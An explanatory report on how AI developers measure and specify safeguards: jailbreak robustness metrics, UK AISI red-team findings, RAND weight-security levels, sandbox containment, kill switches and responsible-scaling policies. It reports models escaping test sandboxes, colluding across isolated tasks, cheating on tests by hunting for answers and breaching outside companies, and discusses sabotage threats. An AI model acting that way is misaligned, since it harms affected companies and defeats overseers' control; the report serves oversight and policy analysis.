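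The success rate also doesn't measure how good the help is. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two evasion techniques. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. A novice who cannot tell good instructions from bad may gain little from the first and rather more from the second, but both would count equally in a simple success rate.

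**Expert hours to a universal jailbreak** more closely measure what a developer wants to know, which is how much effort an attacker has to invest. The 3,700 hours in the 2025 demonstration are the total for all participants, while the 30 hours in the 2026 paper are the time one successful attack took, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Expert hours also don't account for reuse. If the finder publishes the jailbreak, then until the developer fixes the vulnerability, other attackers need no expertise and hardly any time to use it.

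The **share of misuse detected** is the number of harmful uses that the monitoring catches divided by the number that occur. Nobody knows how many occur, because undetected misuse is not recorded. OpenAI estimates its monitor's performance from difficult examples drawn from real traffic, its own investigations and synthetic conversations. This is reasonable, but it cannot reveal a kind of misuse that nobody at the company has thought of.

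Detection is also difficult because serious misuse is rare. Suppose one exchange in a million is dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. In 100 million exchanges, it catches 95 dangerous ones and flags about 50,000 harmless ones. A developer can reasonably block 50,000 answers but can't sensibly ban 50,000 customers, so enforcement needs further review and is slower than a filter.

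That makes the **time from detection to action** a separate quantity. It may be a fraction of a second for an output classifier and much longer for an account review. It is measured only from the alarm, so a developer could report a fast response to misuse that had gone on for weeks before the alarm. In OpenAI's escape of 20 September 2026, the alarm came quickly but stopping the work took far longer. A target should therefore limit both the time to the alarm and the time from the alarm to action. There should also be a limit on repair time, measured from the first report of a jailbreak until it no longer works.

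Finally, the **wrongful refusal rate** is the share of legitimate requests that the safeguards block. Developers often publish the share of all traffic refused instead. That figure includes correct refusals, and it hides how often the safeguards block people who ask about subjects such as toxins, because most users never do. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra's safeguards allowed 95.3% of benign requests about biology, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a wrongful refusal rate of 4.7%, nearly a hundred times the 0.05% of general traffic that Anthropic's final system refused. The two figures describe different companies' products, but the gap shows how much the rate depends on which users are counted. In the same test, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2%.

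These two changes should be judged together, because a developer can nearly always catch more misuse by lowering the score at which a classifier intervenes, but it will then refuse more honest customers. Anthropic's prototype shows how large this tradeoff can be. A robustness target therefore means little unless the developer has to meet it with the settings it uses for paying customers. Estimating residual risk from these figures is harder, and that risk also depends on whether the same attack defeats several layers.

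### What the UK's AI Security Institute has measured

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, has published the most useful outside figures. Its main measure is the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak with a high success rate. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The newer system's safeguards against biological misuse took 40 times as much expert effort to defeat. AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

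*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports the underlying times, which rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Xander Davies leads the institute's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. Protection varied widely by subject. In one comparison, biological misuse took 5 hours and other harmful content took 10 minutes, so a developer's biology result alone is a poor guide to its protection in other areas. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones.

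Davies also found that more capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. Scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). He attributes the improvement to deliberate engineering, so a developer can't assume that the next model's safeguards will improve along with its abilities.

The 2026 results are similar. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over many steps. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that the newest ChatGPT's cyber safeguards took about six hours to break, probably in the same test. This figure and the earlier seven hours concern different subjects, so they do not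 show a decline. In February, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a machine can search for jailbreaks, expert hours will underestimate what an attacker can achieve, and testers will need to report computing costs as well.

Six hours is long enough to discourage someone acting on impulse, but it is less than a day's work for an organised group. Criminals might need longer, because the institute's staff are unusually skilled and sometimes have help that criminals lack. In an earlier test of its safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave the staff prototypes, versions of the model with certain guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also turned off some protections so that they could test others separately.

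These figures predate Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Four private companies tested Astra's safeguards with more access than ordinary customers have, and none found a jailbreak that made the model give forbidden help while leaving it capable enough to be dangerous. OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. One part of that search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. OpenAI still expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

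### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks in a fixed set, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On high-risk biology, Astra refused 97.3% and Sol 5.8%. The test covers the model without its classifiers, which would stop some of the attacks that got through. Even so, these numbers overstate how well the model would resist a determined attacker, for several reasons.

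A fixed test gives an average over attempts, whereas an attacker needs to succeed only once. If the model refuses each attempt with probability *q*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − *q*ⁿ.

An attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts if a measure blocks 91.5% of them, or in 26 attempts if it blocks 97.3%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. Some attackers will repeat a poor idea and fail every time, but a good attacker learns from each refusal and becomes more likely to succeed.

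The choice of attacks also affects the comparison. OpenAI generated the prompts with automated attackers instructed to defeat its earlier models, not Astra, which is why the earlier models did so badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which is a fair check on whether Astra had only learned to recognise familiar attacks. But even these prompts were designed to defeat older models, and a real attacker would look for weaknesses in Astra itself. A set of attack prompts also becomes less informative each time a developer trains against it, because the score can rise while other weaknesses remain.

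OpenAI's second test addresses part of this problem. Its attackers converse with the model and change their approach in response to its answers. The model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test. This is stronger evidence than its result on the fixed set, though it still depends on how skilled the attackers are and how long they may continue.

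Anthropic's 2025 results show how much automated and public tests can differ. In the automated test, classifiers stopped more than 95% of jailbreaks. When the company invited the public to attack a system that used the technique, someone found a universal jailbreak within a week. Both results were accurate, but the automated test didn't involve people who could look for the few per cent of attacks that still worked.

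Monitoring tests have the same weakness, because when a monitor catches every attack, the test may have included only attacks that were easy to catch. In November 2026, UK AISI published a case study on how the choice of attack strategy can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable.

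## How do containment measures work, and how is their strength measured?

Containment has to guard against people who want to steal the model's weights, and against the model itself getting out of the environment where its developer trains or tests it. Much of the defence against theft comes from ordinary computer security. Developers had little experience with models getting out before 2026, and they still have no agreed way to measure how well they handle that problem.

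### Who might take the weights, and how

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the main reference on weight theft. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, from hobbyists to the most capable states. Attackers in each class can do everything that those in weaker classes can.

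RAND lists 38 ways attackers could obtain a model's weights, in nine groups. Many, such as exploiting software flaws, stolen passwords and badly configured systems, are familiar from other break-ins. Others involve going through suppliers, getting into the building, or bribing or blackmailing employees. A few, including distillation, are specific to AI. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against real targets.

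For each route and class of attacker, the experts scored from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. RAND then defined five security levels, each meant to stop one class. It generally assigns a measure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route the measure blocks. Eight routes are probably infeasible for the three weakest classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest, so a company that plans only for criminals may have no defence against attacks by those routes.

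| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures added at this level | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates | No set number |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | No set number |
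| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Centralised storage, narrow interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, strict application allow-lists | 4 |
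| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely disconnected network, supervised access for everyone, severe limits on suppliers | 8 |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The number of independent layers rises because, from SL3 upwards, RAND assumes that attackers have access or abilities the defenders don't expect, such as a job at the company or knowledge of unreported software flaws.

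Strong protection against one group of attack routes does not make up for weak protection against another. A company can guard its main copy of the weights well and still have them stolen from a forgotten backup. RAND therefore advises companies to complete the measures at one level before spending heavily on the next, except for measures that take years to build. It also presents the lists as benchmarks, not a complete standard, so two companies could interpret "SL3" differently.

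A security level also doesn't give the probability of a leak, which a developer needs to estimate residual risk. RAND defines SL3 as a system that can "likely" stop its class of attackers. The definition of SL5 is weaker still, and requires only a plausible claim that the system stops most top-priority operations. The experts' scores are for a single operation, but a famous company attracts many. If ten independent groups each make one attempt in a year, with a 5% chance of success per attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

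### How the main protections for weights work

Centralised storage comes first because most other protections depend on it. A company has to know where every copy of the weights is before it can control or monitor access. At SL2, the weights stay on servers and off local devices. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that some developers were still short of that standard and sometimes kept weights on researchers' laptops. At SL3, even authorised staff can reach the weights only through software that lets them run or study the model but makes it hard to copy.

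A limit on outgoing data exploits the size of the weights, which take up terabytes in a frontier model. If the weights have size *W*, the system can send out at most *r* per second, and a thief can use a fraction *f* of that traffic without anyone noticing, the theft takes

*t* = *W* / (*f r*).

In an invented example, a research cluster holds 2 terabytes of weights and limits outgoing data to 1 megabyte per second, enough for roughly 250,000 words or word fragments of text each second. A thief who could use the whole connection would need 23 days to copy the weights. One who could safely use only 1% of it would need more than six years. A popular public service might have to send out a hundred times as much text, so its limit would have to be a hundred times higher, and a thief using 1% of that would need only 23 days. Compressing the weights would shorten all of these times.

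RAND's experts disagreed about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The example suggests that both groups could be right about different systems, because the limit protects a research cluster far better than a busy product. At SL4, the limit has to be built into the hardware so that an attacker who takes over the software can't raise it.

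Confidential computing protects a model's weights while the model is running. Companies can easily encrypt weights in storage or in transit, but an ordinary chip has to decrypt them to use them, and whoever controls the machine may then be able to read them from its memory. Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware. The hardware can also prove which software it is running before it receives the key.

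RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step for protecting weights, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compared the technology with the needs of SL5 in March 2026 and still found gaps. For example, some of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, and vendors of commercial confidential computing products don't claim that they withstand physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop, so AI companies need to tell chip makers their requirements long before they need the chips.

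RAND includes strict application allow-lists in SL4, so that computers run only approved software. For machines that hold the weights, Thiergart and colleagues also require every piece of code to pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature before it runs. This slows down researchers, who often want to change their code several times a day. To reduce the burden, their draft keeps experiments run by AI models in a less restricted area, away from the weights. Even with a perfect list, a combination of approved operations might leak data, and current chips have no mechanism to prevent that.

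Two-person approval means that no employee can carry out a sensitive action alone. RAND introduces approval by several people at SL3, and Thiergart and colleagues require it for critical operations on protected models. It defends well against a single bribed employee, but it fails if the second person is complicit or approves requests without reading them. A company can measure careless approval by submitting improper requests as a test and counting how many are approved.

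Insider-threat programmes combine background checks, training, monitoring and ways for staff to report concerns. RAND's SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. SL3 does cover them, partly by reducing the number of people who can access the weights. Some experts wanted that number in the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or impossible. Good interfaces make this reduction easier, because researchers who can use them to run experiments on the weights have less need to handle the file directly.

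### What SL4 and SL5 would require

The lower levels mostly call for good practice, applied without exceptions. At SL4, a company can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and it may have to change how it sets up its data centres. RAND also wants the security team to have experience with intelligence agencies and the authority to refuse compromises that other departments ask for. Experts agreed much less about what these upper levels need. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously obstruct a top-priority state operation.

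In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is the most detailed attempt since then to work out what SL5 would involve. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, and its contributors include security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic. The attacker in the draft is an operation equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend several years and up to $1 billion on the attack.

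The draft puts development, training and internal use on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights are kept in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. Physical limits on the connections are meant to prevent theft even if every other protection fails. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. This could rule out training one model across several distant sites, because the sites would need to exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this and speculate that, for some kinds of training, sites could exchange updates by physical delivery once a day.

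Staff fall into five levels of sensitivity, and those at the top face interviews, close monitoring and restrictions after they leave. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without the government, and whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material in outside training data.

The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to. It assumes that they will have finished the slow work before the six months begin, including secure buildings, hardware procurement and staff vetting.

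The disconnected network is also a problem for any company that sells access to its model, because a public service needs a connection to its customers. RAND thought more research was needed before a product could meet SL5. Thiergart and colleagues focus mainly on an AI company close to automating its own research. Such a company might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling it, and could then afford to keep it offline.

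*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter analysis, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, which would mean they have reasonable protection against criminals but little against a determined state. *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, attributes the gap to competition, since a company that adopted SL5 alone would slow its research and fall behind. Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, similarly argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces won't solve the problem alone, and proposes a national effort. Companies have a commercial reason to protect their weights, but most of the harm from a stolen model could fall on other people.

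### Insiders and suppliers in 2026

TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested* that an OpenAI engineer was arrested on 9 October 2026, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

In the other case, researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* that Cathedral said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but found no access to model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral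 of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

There is no evidence that anyone directly attacked the protections around the weights in either case, so neither case shows that those protections work. The Anthropic case is consistent with good separation between office systems and the weights, which centralised storage should achieve. It also shows why RAND asks at SL3 that suppliers' security match the company's own.

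*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes an earlier incident in which outsiders got closer to a model. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced a limited release of its Mythos Preview model, an unauthorised group reached the model through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. Using a model is less serious than copying its weights, because the developer can cut off the access. But Anthropic still lost control of who was using a model it had released only to selected customers, and strong encryption of the weights would not have prevented this.

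The allegation against the OpenAI engineer points to another gap in weight security. A microphone can't record terabytes of weights, but it could pick up how a company trains its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the earlier framework to these secrets, with 44 attack routes and five security levels that parallel those for weights. The secrets are harder to protect than weights because they exist in documents, code and people's memories, and a short conversation may be enough to pass one on. RAND still considers the task manageable, and thinks most frontier developers may already follow many of the lower-level practices. A framework that commits a developer to a security level for the weights alone does not cover these secrets, even though they could help a rival build a similar model.

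### Keeping a model inside its environment

A model under training may take an enormous number of actions, including running code it has just written. The developer has to let it act without giving it access to anything that matters, and can use several measures to do so.

- **Offline training** removes the connection to the internet. The developer has to supply in advance whatever software and documents the tasks require.
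- **Isolation** confines each task to a sandbox, usually a virtual computer that holds only what the task needs. Good isolation also separates tasks from each other, so that models meant to work alone cannot share information.
- **Narrow permissions** limit what a model or a supporting program can do even if something goes wrong. The developer grants access for a particular job and doesn't leave it in place afterwards.
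- **Activity monitoring** looks for signs that a model is trying to get around these limits, in its actions and its written reasoning.
- **A stop mechanism** lets people or software halt a task quickly.

Some of these measures also protect the weights from theft, but a measure that prevents theft may do little to stop a model from escaping. The clearest example is the limit on outgoing data, which slows theft because the weights are huge. The instructions needed to attack another company's computers are tiny, so a connection slow enough to delay a thief for years could still carry all of them.

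### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got past their isolation, reached the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was responsible for most of this activity. Models that were supposed to work separately also cooperated. The models obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's customer data was not affected.

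The models were trying to cheat on their tests by finding the answers elsewhere. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the models discussed with each other. Some models identified the activity as improper and declined to take part, but enough others continued for the attack to succeed.

The timing is a serious problem for OpenAI's account of its controls. An internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 5 July the company opened a security incident, fixed the problems it understood and resumed the tests. By 8 July the models were back online, and by 11 July they had broken into Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer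 to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert came only on 19 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models on 20 July and announced the link a day later.

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first known internet access and the alert that led to an effective response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. A better sandbox would not have prevented those failures. The people who saw the early signs had different information from the people who ran the July response.

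OpenAI's monitors were not running on these tests, but the company later found that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour, so this is weaker evidence than a test on a different incident would be. In a later test, the instructions and controls from the public version of ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

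Models have escaped at other developers too. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had left a test and breached three companies. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026), a press report on the US congressman's website, describes a Meta model that hacked an outside system after a testing contractor made a configuration error. The Meta case shows that this half of containment also depends on a developer's suppliers, because a company can specify an excellent sandbox for its own laboratory and still send the model to a contractor with a worse one.

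### What OpenAI paused and changed

Besides the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a limited way to run code and reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant amount of work on Astra was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible for the incident.

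OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any code a model has written. It redesigned its networks so that breaking one component should not by itself open a route to the internet or other internal systems. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced permanent access rights, and began using its own models to test the boundaries continuously.

The new monitoring starts with simple detectors that check the model's internal activity for every word or word fragment it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing cost of this activity. A company under commercial pressure would be tempted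 to reduce this substantial cost by monitoring less.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, or they are expected to pause the activity. This is a good rule because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. OpenAI has also written clearer rules on who can halt a run and who can approve its restart. Its eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

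These changes did not prevent the smaller escape of 20 September. Monitoring worked quickly that day, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed, which would help explain why stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training again.

In October, OpenAI described offline environments for training and testing, with several layers of isolation. It had its strongest models attack these environments before it resumed frontier training. The models found weaknesses in the virtual machines, the barriers to the internet and the separation between tasks. These findings suggest that the test was demanding, but they don't show how many weaknesses remain, and a more capable model may find some that today's models can't.

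### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

In November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research work. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It connects every research task in which a model produces output, including training, testing and data processing.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that a model in research needs permission each time it asks the servers to generate more output. When somebody orders a stop, Control Room marks the task as cancelled and the servers refuse its next request. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the servers temporarily store recent permissions. OpenAI is trying to make it immediate.

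If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests until it is working again. Engineers call this "failing closed". A model that disabled its own stop mechanism would therefore stop itself. 凤凰网 reports that this protection covers all research on frontier models and that OpenAI is extending it to other research. The public service has separate procedures for taking a model offline.

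The 35 seconds are only the last part of the time an escaped model has. OpenAI's published figures cover several stages:

| Stage | OpenAI's figure | Time or activity it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| From suspicious activity surfacing in the monitoring system to an alert | Aim of 30 minutes | Anything the system has not yet noticed |
| From a severe alert to a pause, unless staff show that it is false | 30 minutes | Warnings that nobody treats as severe |
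| From a decision to the end of the model's output | At most 35 seconds | Programs the model has already started elsewhere |

If each stage took its full time, the model could continue for just over an hour, and the 35 seconds would make up about 1% of that. Making the stop immediate would therefore change little in the worst case, while faster alerts and decisions would help much more. This is a strong argument for letting software order the stop in severe cases. 凤凰网 reports that the monitoring system can already pause some tasks directly. In September, the alert came within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. If Control Room had been working then and the reviewer had decided at once, the model would have stopped in less than 20 minutes.

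### A shared scale for theft, but not for escape

A developer that promises SL3 for its weights tells outsiders which attackers it intends to stop. Outsiders can then look up the measures RAND considers necessary, ask which ones are missing, and compare the promise with another company's. The scale has weaknesses, including experts' disagreements about its upper levels and its lack of probabilities, but it is good enough to serve as a control target.

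No settled scale of this kind exists for containing a capable model. A company may promise "strong isolation" or "sandboxed testing", but neither phrase specifies how capable a model the sandbox can hold. RAND's attacker classes can't be applied directly because they describe human outsiders and insiders. A model under test starts inside the company's systems, works much faster than a person and may run as thousands of copies. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a distinct kind of insider threat. They expect many of the defences against states to help, but their first draft leaves measures specific to this threat to later versions.

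The opponent also changes more quickly. A criminal group may improve over several years, whereas a developer's next training run can produce a model that is much better at hacking. An unchanged sandbox that held the last model may not hold the new one. A containment level would therefore have to refer to the ability of the model inside, and the developer would have to retest the sandbox for each new model, ideally with an attacker at least as capable as that model. This is difficult for a company's most advanced model, because the only attacker of equal ability may be the model itself.

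Until a common scale exists, a developer can still set targets for the parts it can measure. It might require that no single failure gives a model internet access, that monitoring covers every task involving tools, and that a model stops producing output within ten minutes of its first forbidden connection. The developer could test the last requirement by staging escapes without warning the staff on duty. Because "we tested the sandbox" could mean an afternoon's work or months of it, the developer should also state how much computing power the models attacking the sandbox used and how many times they escaped.

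## How do developers' frameworks specify these measures?

Developers write their requirements in three styles, often within one document. In the most concrete style, they name the measure. One of OpenAI's requirements for its more dangerous models is that "Employees must authenticate using multi-factor authentication". An auditor could check this quickly, but even full compliance would not show how hard the weights are to steal.

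Another approach is to specify the outcome and let the company choose the means. OpenAI's main rule is that a dangerous model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before release. The rule covers unforeseen attacks, but someone has to decide what counts as sufficient.

Anthropic has recently moved towards specifying the evidence developers should provide. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, recommends that a developer "make a strong argument" that its model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. The policy lets the developer choose its own measures and sets no numerical target.

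The table compares three companies' policies. The OpenAI column describes the version in force when an OpenAI model first reached the company's highest danger level.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Help with known or novel chemical and biological weapons; opportunity for serious sabotage by a model; automated research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated research |
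| Named deployment measures | Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, attack testing, bug bounties | Examples only, such as refusals, monitoring and identity checks | Examples only, such as safety training and monitoring |
| Named containment measures | Existing security controls; complete logs of AI development as a goal | Layered security, minimal access rights, multifactor login, outside audits | Mostly left to the RAND level |
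| Control target | Protections no weaker than today's | Risk "sufficiently" minimised | SL2 to SL4 for the weights; an adequate safety case for release |
| Firmness | Company plans, beside stricter recommendations for the whole industry | A requirement, with the final decision left to company leaders | Recommendations that may depend on what other developers do |
| If the company misses the target | It explains the gap; it promises delay only in certain competitive situations | High: no release. Critical: development halts until standards exist | No release until the company accepts the safety case |

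### Anthropic before 2026

Anthropic's earlier policies grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, the highest level the company defined in detail, was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk at an acceptable level. GovAI therefore describes the old policy as including a commitment to pause.

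In October 2024, Anthropic published its plans for meeting the two ASL-3 standards, one for deployment and one for security. Deployment would have four layers: access rules suited to each group of users, classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and rapid repair when someone finds a jailbreak. The security plans named more than a dozen measures, including approval by several people before anyone gains access to the model weights, computers that run only approved software, and fake weights placed as bait for intruders.

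Anthropic described these plans as non-binding, and the binding text was becoming less specific. Version 2.0, released the same month, replaced particular ASL-3 safeguards with overall standards and requirements for meeting them, so that Anthropic could change its methods as it learned more. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum post about that revision, notes that the first policy had used "containment" to cover both theft by people and a model copying its own weights out of the company, while the new version covered only security. The first policy had required little against self-copying at ASL-3. The narrowing looked more important than it had in 2024 after several developers' models got out of their test environments.

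Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before it first activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025. On 14 May, it widened an exclusion so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic argued that the main danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to make this possible. It also said that few employees were capable of stealing a model.

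The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable, but the argument based on the number of capable employees is weak, because one thief who published the weights would give many people a model without safeguards.

ASL-4 and the levels above it stayed largely undefined. Anthropic had promised to define each level's tests before building models at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025 because it had found that dangerous abilities do not emerge in distinct groups. In February 2026, it stopped setting required levels for future models.

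One was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, and those results were also ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

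Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest levels alone, and cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not currently possible. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but thought this would defeat their purpose. That was a real danger, and it is better to withdraw a promise openly than to make it meaningless without saying so. But the commitment to pause did not depend on knowing what ASL-4 should contain, because a company without adequate protections would have had to wait until it had them.

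### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

Anthropic now publishes two sets of measures: those it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do, and those it thinks every frontier developer would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. Both sets cover four dangers. These don't include cyberattacks by customers, although cybersecurity is the area where OpenAI's models have reached their most dangerous level.

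For models that can help people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that using or stealing such a model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophe, and it expects to meet this recommendation itself.

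Anthropic's own plan differs from its recommendations for the industry when a model can help design new weapons. Such a model could replace one of the few hundred or so specialists in the world whose knowledge a well-funded team would otherwise need. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect these models against well-resourced attackers, which would probably require security roughly at SL4. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise governments on detecting such threats. The guaranteed strength of the controls therefore stays the same as the model's capability rises, which allows a higher residual risk for the more dangerous model, although Anthropic may do more than it guarantees.

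The SL4 recommendation could also change, because Anthropic would set the level according to the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime. If two rival companies or countries were both bound by such a regime, neither would have to defend its weights against the other. This makes sense if governments can enforce the regime, but the required security then depends on a political judgement as well as on the model's abilities.

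The third danger is a model with enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage that could contribute to a later catastrophe. This is most plausible inside AI companies, where a model might manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. Anthropic recommends a strong argument that the model will not commit such sabotage. While the model is weak, the argument can rest mostly on what it cannot do. Later, the argument would need some mix of restricted access, review of the model's code, monitoring, and evidence that the model does not tend to deceive people. Anthropic plans to report on its models' tendencies and its monitoring. It expects to keep meeting the recommendation but does not guarantee this.

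The strictest recommendations apply to models that automate research. Anthropic thinks the developer of such a model should be able to show that even its own chief executive could not misuse the model to cause a catastrophe. It also wants analysts to consider whether an AI system has manipulated the evidence they are using. Anthropic itself plans unconventional security research, complete logs of important AI development work, and internal attack testing that finds more jailbreaks than its public bounty programmes. Most of these plans are goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments, though it says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it failed to reach it. By April 2026, it had met two of the goals, including launching the security research projects.

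Anthropic counts a model as having automated research if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly come from automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

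Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February, in versions 3.1 and 3.4. The July revision covers the case where AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress slow down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed in that case because, it says, a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect an explosion. But AI would then be doing a large part of the work of building AI, which is much of what makes sabotage and theft dangerous. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

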